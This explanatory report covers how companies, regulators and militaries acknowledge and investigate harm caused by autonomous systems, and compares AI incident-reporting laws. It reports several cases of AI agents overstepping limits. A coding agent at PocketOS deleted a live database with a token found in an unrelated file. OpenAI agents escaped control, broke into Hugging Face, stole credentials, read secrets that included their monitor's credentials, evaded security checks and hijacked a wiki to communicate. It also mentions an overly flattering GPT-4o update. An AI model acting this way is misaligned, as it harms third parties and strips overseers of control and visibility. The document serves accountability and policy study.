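# How Organisations Acknowledge and Investigate Harm Caused by Autonomous Systems

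## What follows when an autonomous system harms someone

An *autonomous system* selects and carries out some actions without a person approving each one. Aircraft autopilots, missiles that search for their own targets, driverless taxis and AI agents (programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) all do this, to very different degrees. When one of them hurts somebody, the organisation that ran it usually holds most of the evidence and decides what to admit. Armed forces, aviation, self-driving car companies and AI companies handle this differently, which may affect how likely the same accident is to happen again.

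On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash on a video call to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show footage of the dragging, but a technical fault kept it from playing. NHTSA's rules required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's description, filed that afternoon, left out the dragging, and the company did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash.

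*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a November 2024 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports that Cruise accepted a criminal charge over its false report about the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company keeps its promises. On the day it submitted the false report, Cruise also gave NHTSA a copy of the video that showed the dragging, so the regulator had evidence of the dragging even though the company's own description of the crash was wrong.

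### Five separate responses

An organisation that "takes responsibility" for an accident might do at least five separate things, and Cruise did them at different times and to different standards.

An organisation whose autonomous system harms someone can acknowledge the harm and disclose facts about it. *Acknowledgement* is the organisation's statement that harm occurred and that its own action or system caused it. *Disclosure* means giving facts about an incident to a regulator, the victims, other companies or the public. *Candour* is disclosure that leaves out nothing the recipient would need to judge what happened. Cruise disclosed a good deal the day after the crash, including video, but fell short of candour because its written account stopped before the worst part.

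An investigation looks for the causes of the harm. A *contributing cause* is a condition without which the harm would have been less likely or less severe, and most incidents have several. In the San Francisco crash, they included a driver who hit the woman first and software that could not detect a person under the car. Preventing a recurrence is a further step, which counts as *learning* only if it produces a lasting change in practice that is traceable to the incident and makes a repeat less likely.

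Another response is to hold someone responsible or compensate the people harmed. Much of the argument about this concerns *foreseeability*, which is whether a reasonably careful person in a given position would have expected harm of that kind. Some organisations follow a *just culture*, which means they do not punish people for honest mistakes but may punish gross negligence or deliberate violations. Some philosophers think that autonomous machines create a *responsibility gap*, where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

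After an autonomous system harms someone, the organisation that runs it can acknowledge the harm, share evidence, investigate the cause, change the system or compensate the person, and it can do any one of these without the other four. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist and breaks his wrist. The company could ring him, say that its robot did it, apologise, and do nothing more. It could send the robot's camera footage to the city and take no position on the cause. Its engineers could trace the fault to a sensor that fails in low sun, then neither share the finding nor act on it. It could cut the top speed of every robot overnight without finding out what had gone wrong or telling anyone why. Or its insurer could pay the cyclist's medical bills on condition that he keeps quiet, while the company admits nothing and leaves the sensor unchanged.

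Real cases are messier, but they come apart along the same lines. The Pentagon investigated a US missile strike that killed children at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Four months later the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, according to the South China Morning Post's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026). Tesla offered money without the rest, if the plaintiffs in a fatal Florida crash are right. They told Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, that the company had proposed a confidential settlement, while its public position was that the driver was fully to blame. (Tesla declined to comment on the offer.)

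Cruise eventually did most of the five. It ran an internal investigation and published the findings, parted with the employees it held responsible, and promised a safety compliance programme. But in the agreement it admitted to the false record, and the charge did not concern the crash itself. NHTSA had also fined the company $1.5 million that September for not fully reporting the incident (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), but neither fine compensated the woman.

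All of this depends on somebody noticing an *incident*, an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm. The exact definition varies between laws and databases. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. There is nobody to compensate after a near miss, but an organisation can still disclose, investigate and learn from it.

### What autonomy changes

The most obvious difficulty that autonomy adds to an accident is that no person chose the particular act. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. In a file unrelated to its task, the agent came across a token that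 gave access to PocketOS's cloud hosting. With this token it deleted the storage volume containing the live database.

If an employee had done this, an investigator would first ask what she thought she was deleting. With the agent, the human choices all came earlier. Someone left the token in that file, someone allowed the token to authorise deletions, and someone decided where to store the backups. An account that ends at "the agent did it" misses all of these contributing causes. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

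Organisations can still be tempted to blame the machine and look no further. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Klingebiel, a critic of OpenAI's announcement, said in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company was in effect telling people "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." This is one person's reading of the announcement, but a statement of the kind he describes admits the event and attributes its cause to something else, which is only half an acknowledgement under the definition above.

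Evidence is the next difficulty, as the Florida case shows. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within moments, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot", a file of what its cameras had detected, and marked its own copy for deletion.

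About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found it within minutes on a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it just after the crash. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the central copy. They also report that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony.

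Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, though she made the company repay the plaintiffs' cost of retrieving it. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" and argued that the snapshot helped the defence because it showed that McGee had time to react. Even if Tesla was only clumsy, it failed for more than five years to produce evidence that it considered favourable to itself, and neither the police nor the family could tell whether the file existed. Leaving evidence with the operator can therefore be a problem even when the operator acts in good faith. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026) expected Tesla to appeal. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not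 retrieve it from a car that crashed today.

A car crash at least leaves a wreck, and in this case a chip that the police had kept. An incident with an AI agent may leave outsiders much less. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would need:

- activity logs, including the user's prompts and the agent's chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts);
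- documentation of the system, and access to it;
- information about the tools that the agent could use.

Developers and the companies that deploy agents hold nearly all of this information. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and published material, so they usually lack the sensitive details, which would often explain the failure.

An operator can also hold evidence of harm without having examined it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the dates of one such case. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack. It realised that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Each company held part of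 the record, but nobody put the parts together for four days.

A fault in software exists in every copy, whereas other drivers don't share one driver's lapse. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it overly flattering. Ezell and colleagues call such defects system factors, which can cause whole classes of incidents. They add that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes, each harmless by itself, had combined badly. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation.

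Sharing software also helps the operator, because one correction can be applied to every copy and a company can withdraw a faulty update before anyone understands why it failed. After the San Francisco crash, the state revoked Cruise's permit and, as Transport Topics reports, the company temporarily stopped all its operations. Halting a whole fleet after one crash is reasonable when the same software drives every car, though it would be an odd response to one taxi driver's mistake.

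### Degrees of autonomy

A person's ability to stop a harm depends on how the work was split between person and machine at that moment.

In *decision support*, software recommends and a person decides. Maven, an AI system that the US military uses to help find targets, reportedly recommended the Minab school site. A UN mission put the deaths there at 157. In October 2026, the retired general David Petraeus said he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, and the role of AI remained unresolved. Decision support is not strictly an autonomous system, since a person approves each act. The comparison includes it because someone with little time and no independent source of information may only be approving what the software recommended.

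In *supervised automation*, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, steers and controls speed, but the owner's manual makes the driver responsible throughout. Another example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a sailor normally controls it directly and switches it to an automatic mode when more threats are coming in than a human can track. Supervision in that mode is limited because the sailor cannot keep up with individual shots.

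*Unsupervised agents* take actions that nobody is in a position to stop. The Cruise taxi had no driver, and the PocketOS agent deleted the volume without anyone's approval. Horowitz describes a hypothetical missile that looks for its own target after launch, when no one can overrule it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. DefenseScoop (2023) points out that this includes weapons under an operator's supervision. A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even when a sailor is supervising it. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only recommends targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons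 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, wants to drop the phrase "in the loop". It suggests constant human oversight of each shot, which even conventional guided weapons do not have. He would ask instead whether an accountable person made an informed judgement before authorising force. If he is right, an inquiry into a harm should focus less on who approved the final act and more on what the person who authorised the system knew about it. This helps only if someone outside the chain of command can find out what that person knew.

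### Who investigates

Armed forces normally investigate themselves, starting with a *credibility assessment*, a first ruling on whether a report of civilian harm is likely enough to be true. They may not publish their findings. In July 2026, members of Congress were demanding that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

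In aviation, a state body separate from the airline and the manufacturer, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, normally leads a *no-blame investigation*. Its only purpose is to prevent recurrence, and it is separate from any process that decides punishment or liability.

American self-driving car companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can open its own investigation. State agencies that issue permits can also investigate. Serious cases draw in more agencies. Cruise, for example, was under investigation by NHTSA, the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California agencies at the same time, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

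AI companies normally investigate their own incidents and choose any outside help. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was reviewing the Hugging Face attack with external advisers and under its own Safety and Security Committee. In August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that these reports still left some matters undisclosed.

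## What counts as a reportable incident

Regulators learn about most AI incidents from the company responsible, if at all, and the company only has to report what the law defines as an incident. Few companies voluntarily report much more. CalMatters reports that only three of 13 AI companies in a Stanford study regularly reported incidents. What regulators learn therefore depends heavily on the definition. When the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database, it destroyed property but injured nobody. The most widely used international definition counts this as an incident, but California's law almost certainly wouldn't require anyone to report it.

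### The definitions side by side

The international definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, uses a broader definition that includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Neither definition obliges anyone to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the OECD's monitor draws on reputable news media and that the database accepts submissions from the public. Both therefore depend on somebody outside the company noticing the event.

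The EU AI Act's definition of a *serious incident* is similar to the OECD's but sets a higher threshold. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies the definition to providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some biometric identification systems. Article 55 applies it to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the largest models.

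California's Senate Bill 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report *critical safety incidents*. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds, or limbs:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
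2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that materialises;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model taking one of a few listed actions, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

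New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York will give developers much less time to report incidents than California does. They will have 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

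| Definition | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public can see | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Nobody | None | OECD monitor, through news media | Public database | Voluntary |
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | None | The database | Public database | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish reports | Applies, but with little to apply to |
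| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | No duty to publish reports | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | Closed to records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
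| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from the new office | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now it is hard to see who could owe a report under it. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, and so do identical copies sold later. On that wording, a company could sell one unit in November 2027, go on selling copies for years, and owe no Article 73 report if one of them killed somebody. (Systems for public authorities lose this exemption in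 August 2030.)

Article 55 has more force. The Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but the EU's code of practice does for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest deadline is 15 days. Signatories must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Their reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. California requires far less: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

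The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but a company may still fear that a report will count against it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission unit that will enforce this, had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

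Outsiders see little of what companies report. After OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, although Article 55's only deadline is "without undue delay". California's annual summary will not name the models involved. The state may pass individual reports to legislators, the governor and federal agencies, but another developer with the same weakness would probably learn little from the published summary.

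### Harm that nearly happened

The OECD and EU definitions both require that a system "leads to" harm. If the PocketOS agent had found a token that did not permit deletions, the same attempt would have failed and neither definition would have covered it, but the AI Incident Database would have. SB 53 falls between these because the fourth part of its definition requires no injury or damage but covers only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk.

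The best argument for reporting near misses is that a fault may appear several times before it hurts anyone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's staff saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May 2026, and on-call staff let an evaluation continue after another alert on 27 June. The attack on Hugging Face came in July. If the law had treated the May escape as an incident and allowed 15 days to report it, a regulator would have known by mid-June. The regulator might still have done nothing, since an office like California's is only required to review the reports it receives, but it would have had a few weeks to ask questions before the attack.

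It is difficult to decide which near misses should be reportable. Almost any mistake by an AI agent could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances, so a broad rule would produce more reports than the regulator could handle. A vague rule would leave each company to judge its own near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors already raise so many alerts that sorting them is a burden. Monitors also miss incidents. In one study the paper cites, of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

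A list of specific events would be easier to apply than a general test of whether harm could have happened, because a company would find it harder to dispute that its model got out of the test environment than that the escape was dangerous. The company still has to notice the incident, and in the German wiki case, outside researchers found the takeover. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and Article 73's outer limit runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it.

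### One fault in many copies

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Because every copy of a program has the same faults, the answer can determine whether SB 53 requires a report.

California's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from "a single incident", but the law does not define that term. Suppose that copies of one frontier model work as agents at 60 companies, and the same fault leads each copy to carry out an unsupervised cyberattack that does $20 million of damage and injures no one. If the attacks count as one incident, the total of $1.2 billion passes the threshold and the developer has 15 days to report it. If they count as 60 incidents, each reaches only 2% of the threshold, and the second limb covers none of them.

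Europe can have the opposite problem. A single death is enough for a serious incident, and under Article 73 reports go to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. One fault could therefore produce a dozen reports in a dozen countries, with no single authority responsible for combining them. The July amendment partly addresses this. When the same company makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the company will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to one national authority.

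Small harms to many people are even harder to classify. The update that made GPT-4o overly flattering reached a huge number of users, but perhaps few of them suffered anything a lawyer would call serious. A definition based on serious injury to one person can miss this kind of fault. Companies could file a single report for the fault and add each event as they discover it, which the European code's four-weekly updates would allow. Without a rule like this, a company's incident total is a poor measure of how safe its systems are, because the same fault could count as one incident or as 60.

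### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, breaks into another company's servers and steals credentials and private code, but nobody is hurt. OpenAI's agents did roughly this to Hugging Face. SB 53 can require a report only if the agent runs on a frontier model. A model can qualify even if its developer has never released it, because the law defines frontier models by computing power.

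The first limb does not apply because the agent took code and credentials rather than a frontier model's weights. Even the theft of a frontier model's full weights would trigger it only if someone died or was injured as a result.

The second limb is closer, because the law's list of dangerous conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. The law defines the risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The more natural reading is that this risk materialises when harm on that scale occurs, though a developer's critic could argue that it "materialised" once the agent engaged in the listed conduct, so that any resulting harm counts. Stolen code counts as property, since the law includes intangible property, but a break-in would have to cause more than $1 billion of damage to reach the property threshold.

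The third limb does not apply either because, although the developer has plainly lost control of the model, nobody has died or been injured.

The remaining category is deception against the developer. Breaking into someone else's servers does not by itself involve this, so the bare case does not qualify here either. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because the agents also acted against OpenAI. The Next Web reports that they read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored them. The evaluation firm METR and the research group Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. A lawyer for the developer could reply that evading a check is not deceiving someone. The developer might also invoke the exception for tests, but that covers only tests designed to elicit this kind of deception, and a test of whether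 a model can hack is not obviously one of them. Finally, the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

SB 53 probably does not require a developer to report the break-in alone. If the agent also hid its activity from the developer's monitors, the better reading is that the developer should report it under the fourth limb. A member of the public could report the break-in too, because Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page accepts reports from anyone. However, outsiders would rarely know enough to explain why it qualified.

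European law has a different gap, because Article 55's duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. A break-in might well count as serious harm to property, but OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released. Nobody had shown measurable harm from the wiki takeover, and the European code has no clear deadline for reporting a model that merely behaves in unintended ways.

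### Bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI developers to report such incidents. Three bills would address incident reporting, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would settle the break-in case most directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. It keeps much of California's list but drops the injury requirement for unauthorised access to weights and for loss of control. An agent's escape from its test environment would probably be reportable even if the agent then did nothing.

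The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further in one respect, because it would require developers to report what a model can do as well as what it has done. Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report evidence that a model could, for example, speed up the development of more powerful AI or help with attacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown. For the most serious reports, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Developers could report a capability without deciding whether harm nearly happened, but they would have to test for such capabilities and recognise them.

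The third bill, the Secure AI Development Act, aims to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) shows that it was introduced in the Senate on 21 July and lists no cosponsors or later action.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53 already provides a less drastic way to avoid duplication, because California can let developers comply by following a federal standard if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

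## Acknowledging civilian deaths in military operations

When an American air strike may have killed civilians, the military decides whether the deaths happened and whether it caused them. No regulator receives the report or checks the decision. The military therefore acknowledges deaths only after an internal process, if at all. People approved the strikes described below, though AI helped find targets in some of them. A death caused by a weapon that chose its own target would go through the same process.

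### From an allegation to a payment

An allegation of civilian harm may come from a relative, a journalist, a monitoring group or the military's own video. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* describes how the US military then handles it. An initial review checks whether US forces were operating near that place at that time, and whether the command already has a report of the same event. Allegations that pass go to a civilian harm assessment, the Pentagon's current name for a credibility assessment. The assessor asks whether it is "more likely than not" that US operations caused civilian casualties or damaged civilian property.

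This is a low bar for a single report, but applying it to many reports can badly distort the total. Suppose a command receives ten reports of one death each, and its evidence makes each report 40% likely to be true. The best estimate is four deaths, but the command will record none. If each report were 60% likely to be true, it would record ten deaths when the best estimate is six. A military that gathers little evidence from the ground will tend to be in the first situation, and its official count will then be too low even if every assessor is honest.

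Many cases end with the assessment. In others, a commander orders an administrative inquiry, usually known as an AR 15-6 after the Army regulation that governs it. An investigating officer takes statements from the people involved, reviews the records and should finish with findings and recommendations. The inquiry is not criminal, and any evidence of a crime should go straight to military criminal investigators. The commander's appointment order sets the officer's questions. If it covers only whether the crew followed procedure, the officer may never examine why the target data was wrong. Pentagon rules bar a unit directly involved in the harm from assessing it, but they have no matching rule for the inquiry, which is supposed to be more thorough.

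Since 2018, US law has required the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on civilian casualties from its operations. The military can also offer a victim's family a condolence payment, known as *ex gratia* because it is made without admitting legal liability. Its policy also allows it to provide medical care, make repairs and acknowledge its role. None of these responses is automatic, so a family can have its case accepted at every stage and still receive nothing.

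### Kabul and the assessment files

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a remotely piloted US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military said it had stopped an imminent attack by Islamic State, and General Mark Milley, its most senior officer, called the strike "righteous". *New York Times* reporters reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews, and found that the suspicious containers he had loaded into the car probably held water. On 17 September, a week after they published this, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, called the strike a tragic mistake.

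The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. The Pentagon promised the family condolence payments and punished nobody. Documents that the *Times* later obtained through a lawsuit showed that analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within hours that children were among the dead. The military therefore had good reason to doubt its public account long before retracting it.

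In December 2021, Azmat Khan of the *New York Times* published an analysis of more than 1,300 of the US military's credibility assessments from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged about one in six allegations credible. Its assessors rarely visited the site or spoke to survivors, and the files contained no finding of wrongdoing. The military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

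The full AR 15-6 inquiries had similar weaknesses. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and Columbia Law School studied more than 200 of them. According to Just Security, investigators relied mainly on internal records, rarely sought out witnesses and were highly sceptical of outside information. They also often used flawed or outdated records, as the planners of many strikes had. For example, a record that wrongly lists a house as a military building can lead to a strike and then make the family's complaint look false.

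The US-led coalition against Islamic State accepted responsibility for roughly 1,400 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, estimated more than 8,000. Airwars works largely from local reports and cannot see the coalition's strike records, so it may sometimes attribute another force's bomb to the coalition. Khan and Anand Gopal tested the official figures for the *New York Times Magazine* in 2017 by visiting nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. They found civilian deaths in about one coalition strike in five, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample came from one part of the war, but occasional misattribution could not produce a difference that large.

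### The 2022 plan and the cuts

After the Kabul strike and Khan's reporting, the Pentagon issued its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. The plan set 11 objectives and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and advise commanders. A Defense Department instruction of December 2023 made much of the plan standing policy. The instruction requires commands to have assessment cells, sets out the steps described above and directs assessors to consider evidence from journalists and civil society.

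Much of the new work was done before strikes. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the teams helped commanders check that targets were military sites. They also drew up "no strike" lists that included schools, and could suggest a smaller weapon where many civilians lived nearby.

Starting in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%. He has complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that get in the way of winning. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Its sources say the Pentagon has kept the remaining staff from investigating major incidents. A US official told NPR that Central Command had one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties when the war with Iran began.

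In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department "did not fully implement any" of the plan's objectives by the end of fiscal year 2025, with 133 actions still incomplete (The Intercept, 2026). Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General's Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026) blames the Trump administration for dismantling protections that Congress had required. The cuts removed the people who would have finished the work, but they may not account for every missed deadline, because the plan was already more than two years old when the cuts began.

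### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian officials first reported at least 175 deaths. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although news reports usually call it a girls' school.

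The building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images show that Iran walled it off between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

The first accounts contradicted each other. On 4 March NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) described signs of a precision strike on the base, possibly planned from outdated information. According to Stewart and Ali, Reuters reported the next day that a first internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. But on 7 March President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran". A video released the next day showed a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was using in the war.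 Trump then suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too. He also said he did not know enough about the strike and could live with whatever the investigation showed, according to The Daily Beast.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation which reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. If this is right, the president blamed Iran a week after people in his own government knew the strike was American. Hegseth kept stressing that the United States does not target civilians, but acknowledgement doesn't depend on intent, and his statements did not answer whose missile it was.

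According to the preliminary finding, which became public on 11 March, Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed the school as part of the base. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), one official called it a "targeting error" and another called it "colossal negligence". Two days later, Hegseth announced a full command investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command.

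In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site looked different, but in a system that was not connected to the main target database. According to Bloomberg, the correction never reached the people who needed it. The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. In a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), a senator instead asked why the military had ignored the analyst's concerns and kept revalidating the school as a target.

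These are different failures with different remedies. If officers read the warning and dismissed it, the inquiry needs to find out who they were and what they were thinking. If the warning sat in a database they never opened, replacing those officers would change nothing and the next correction would get lost in the same way. There may have been both kinds of failure. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the war, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). (Whether anyone could have foreseen the strike's result is a separate argument, which depends on details like these.)

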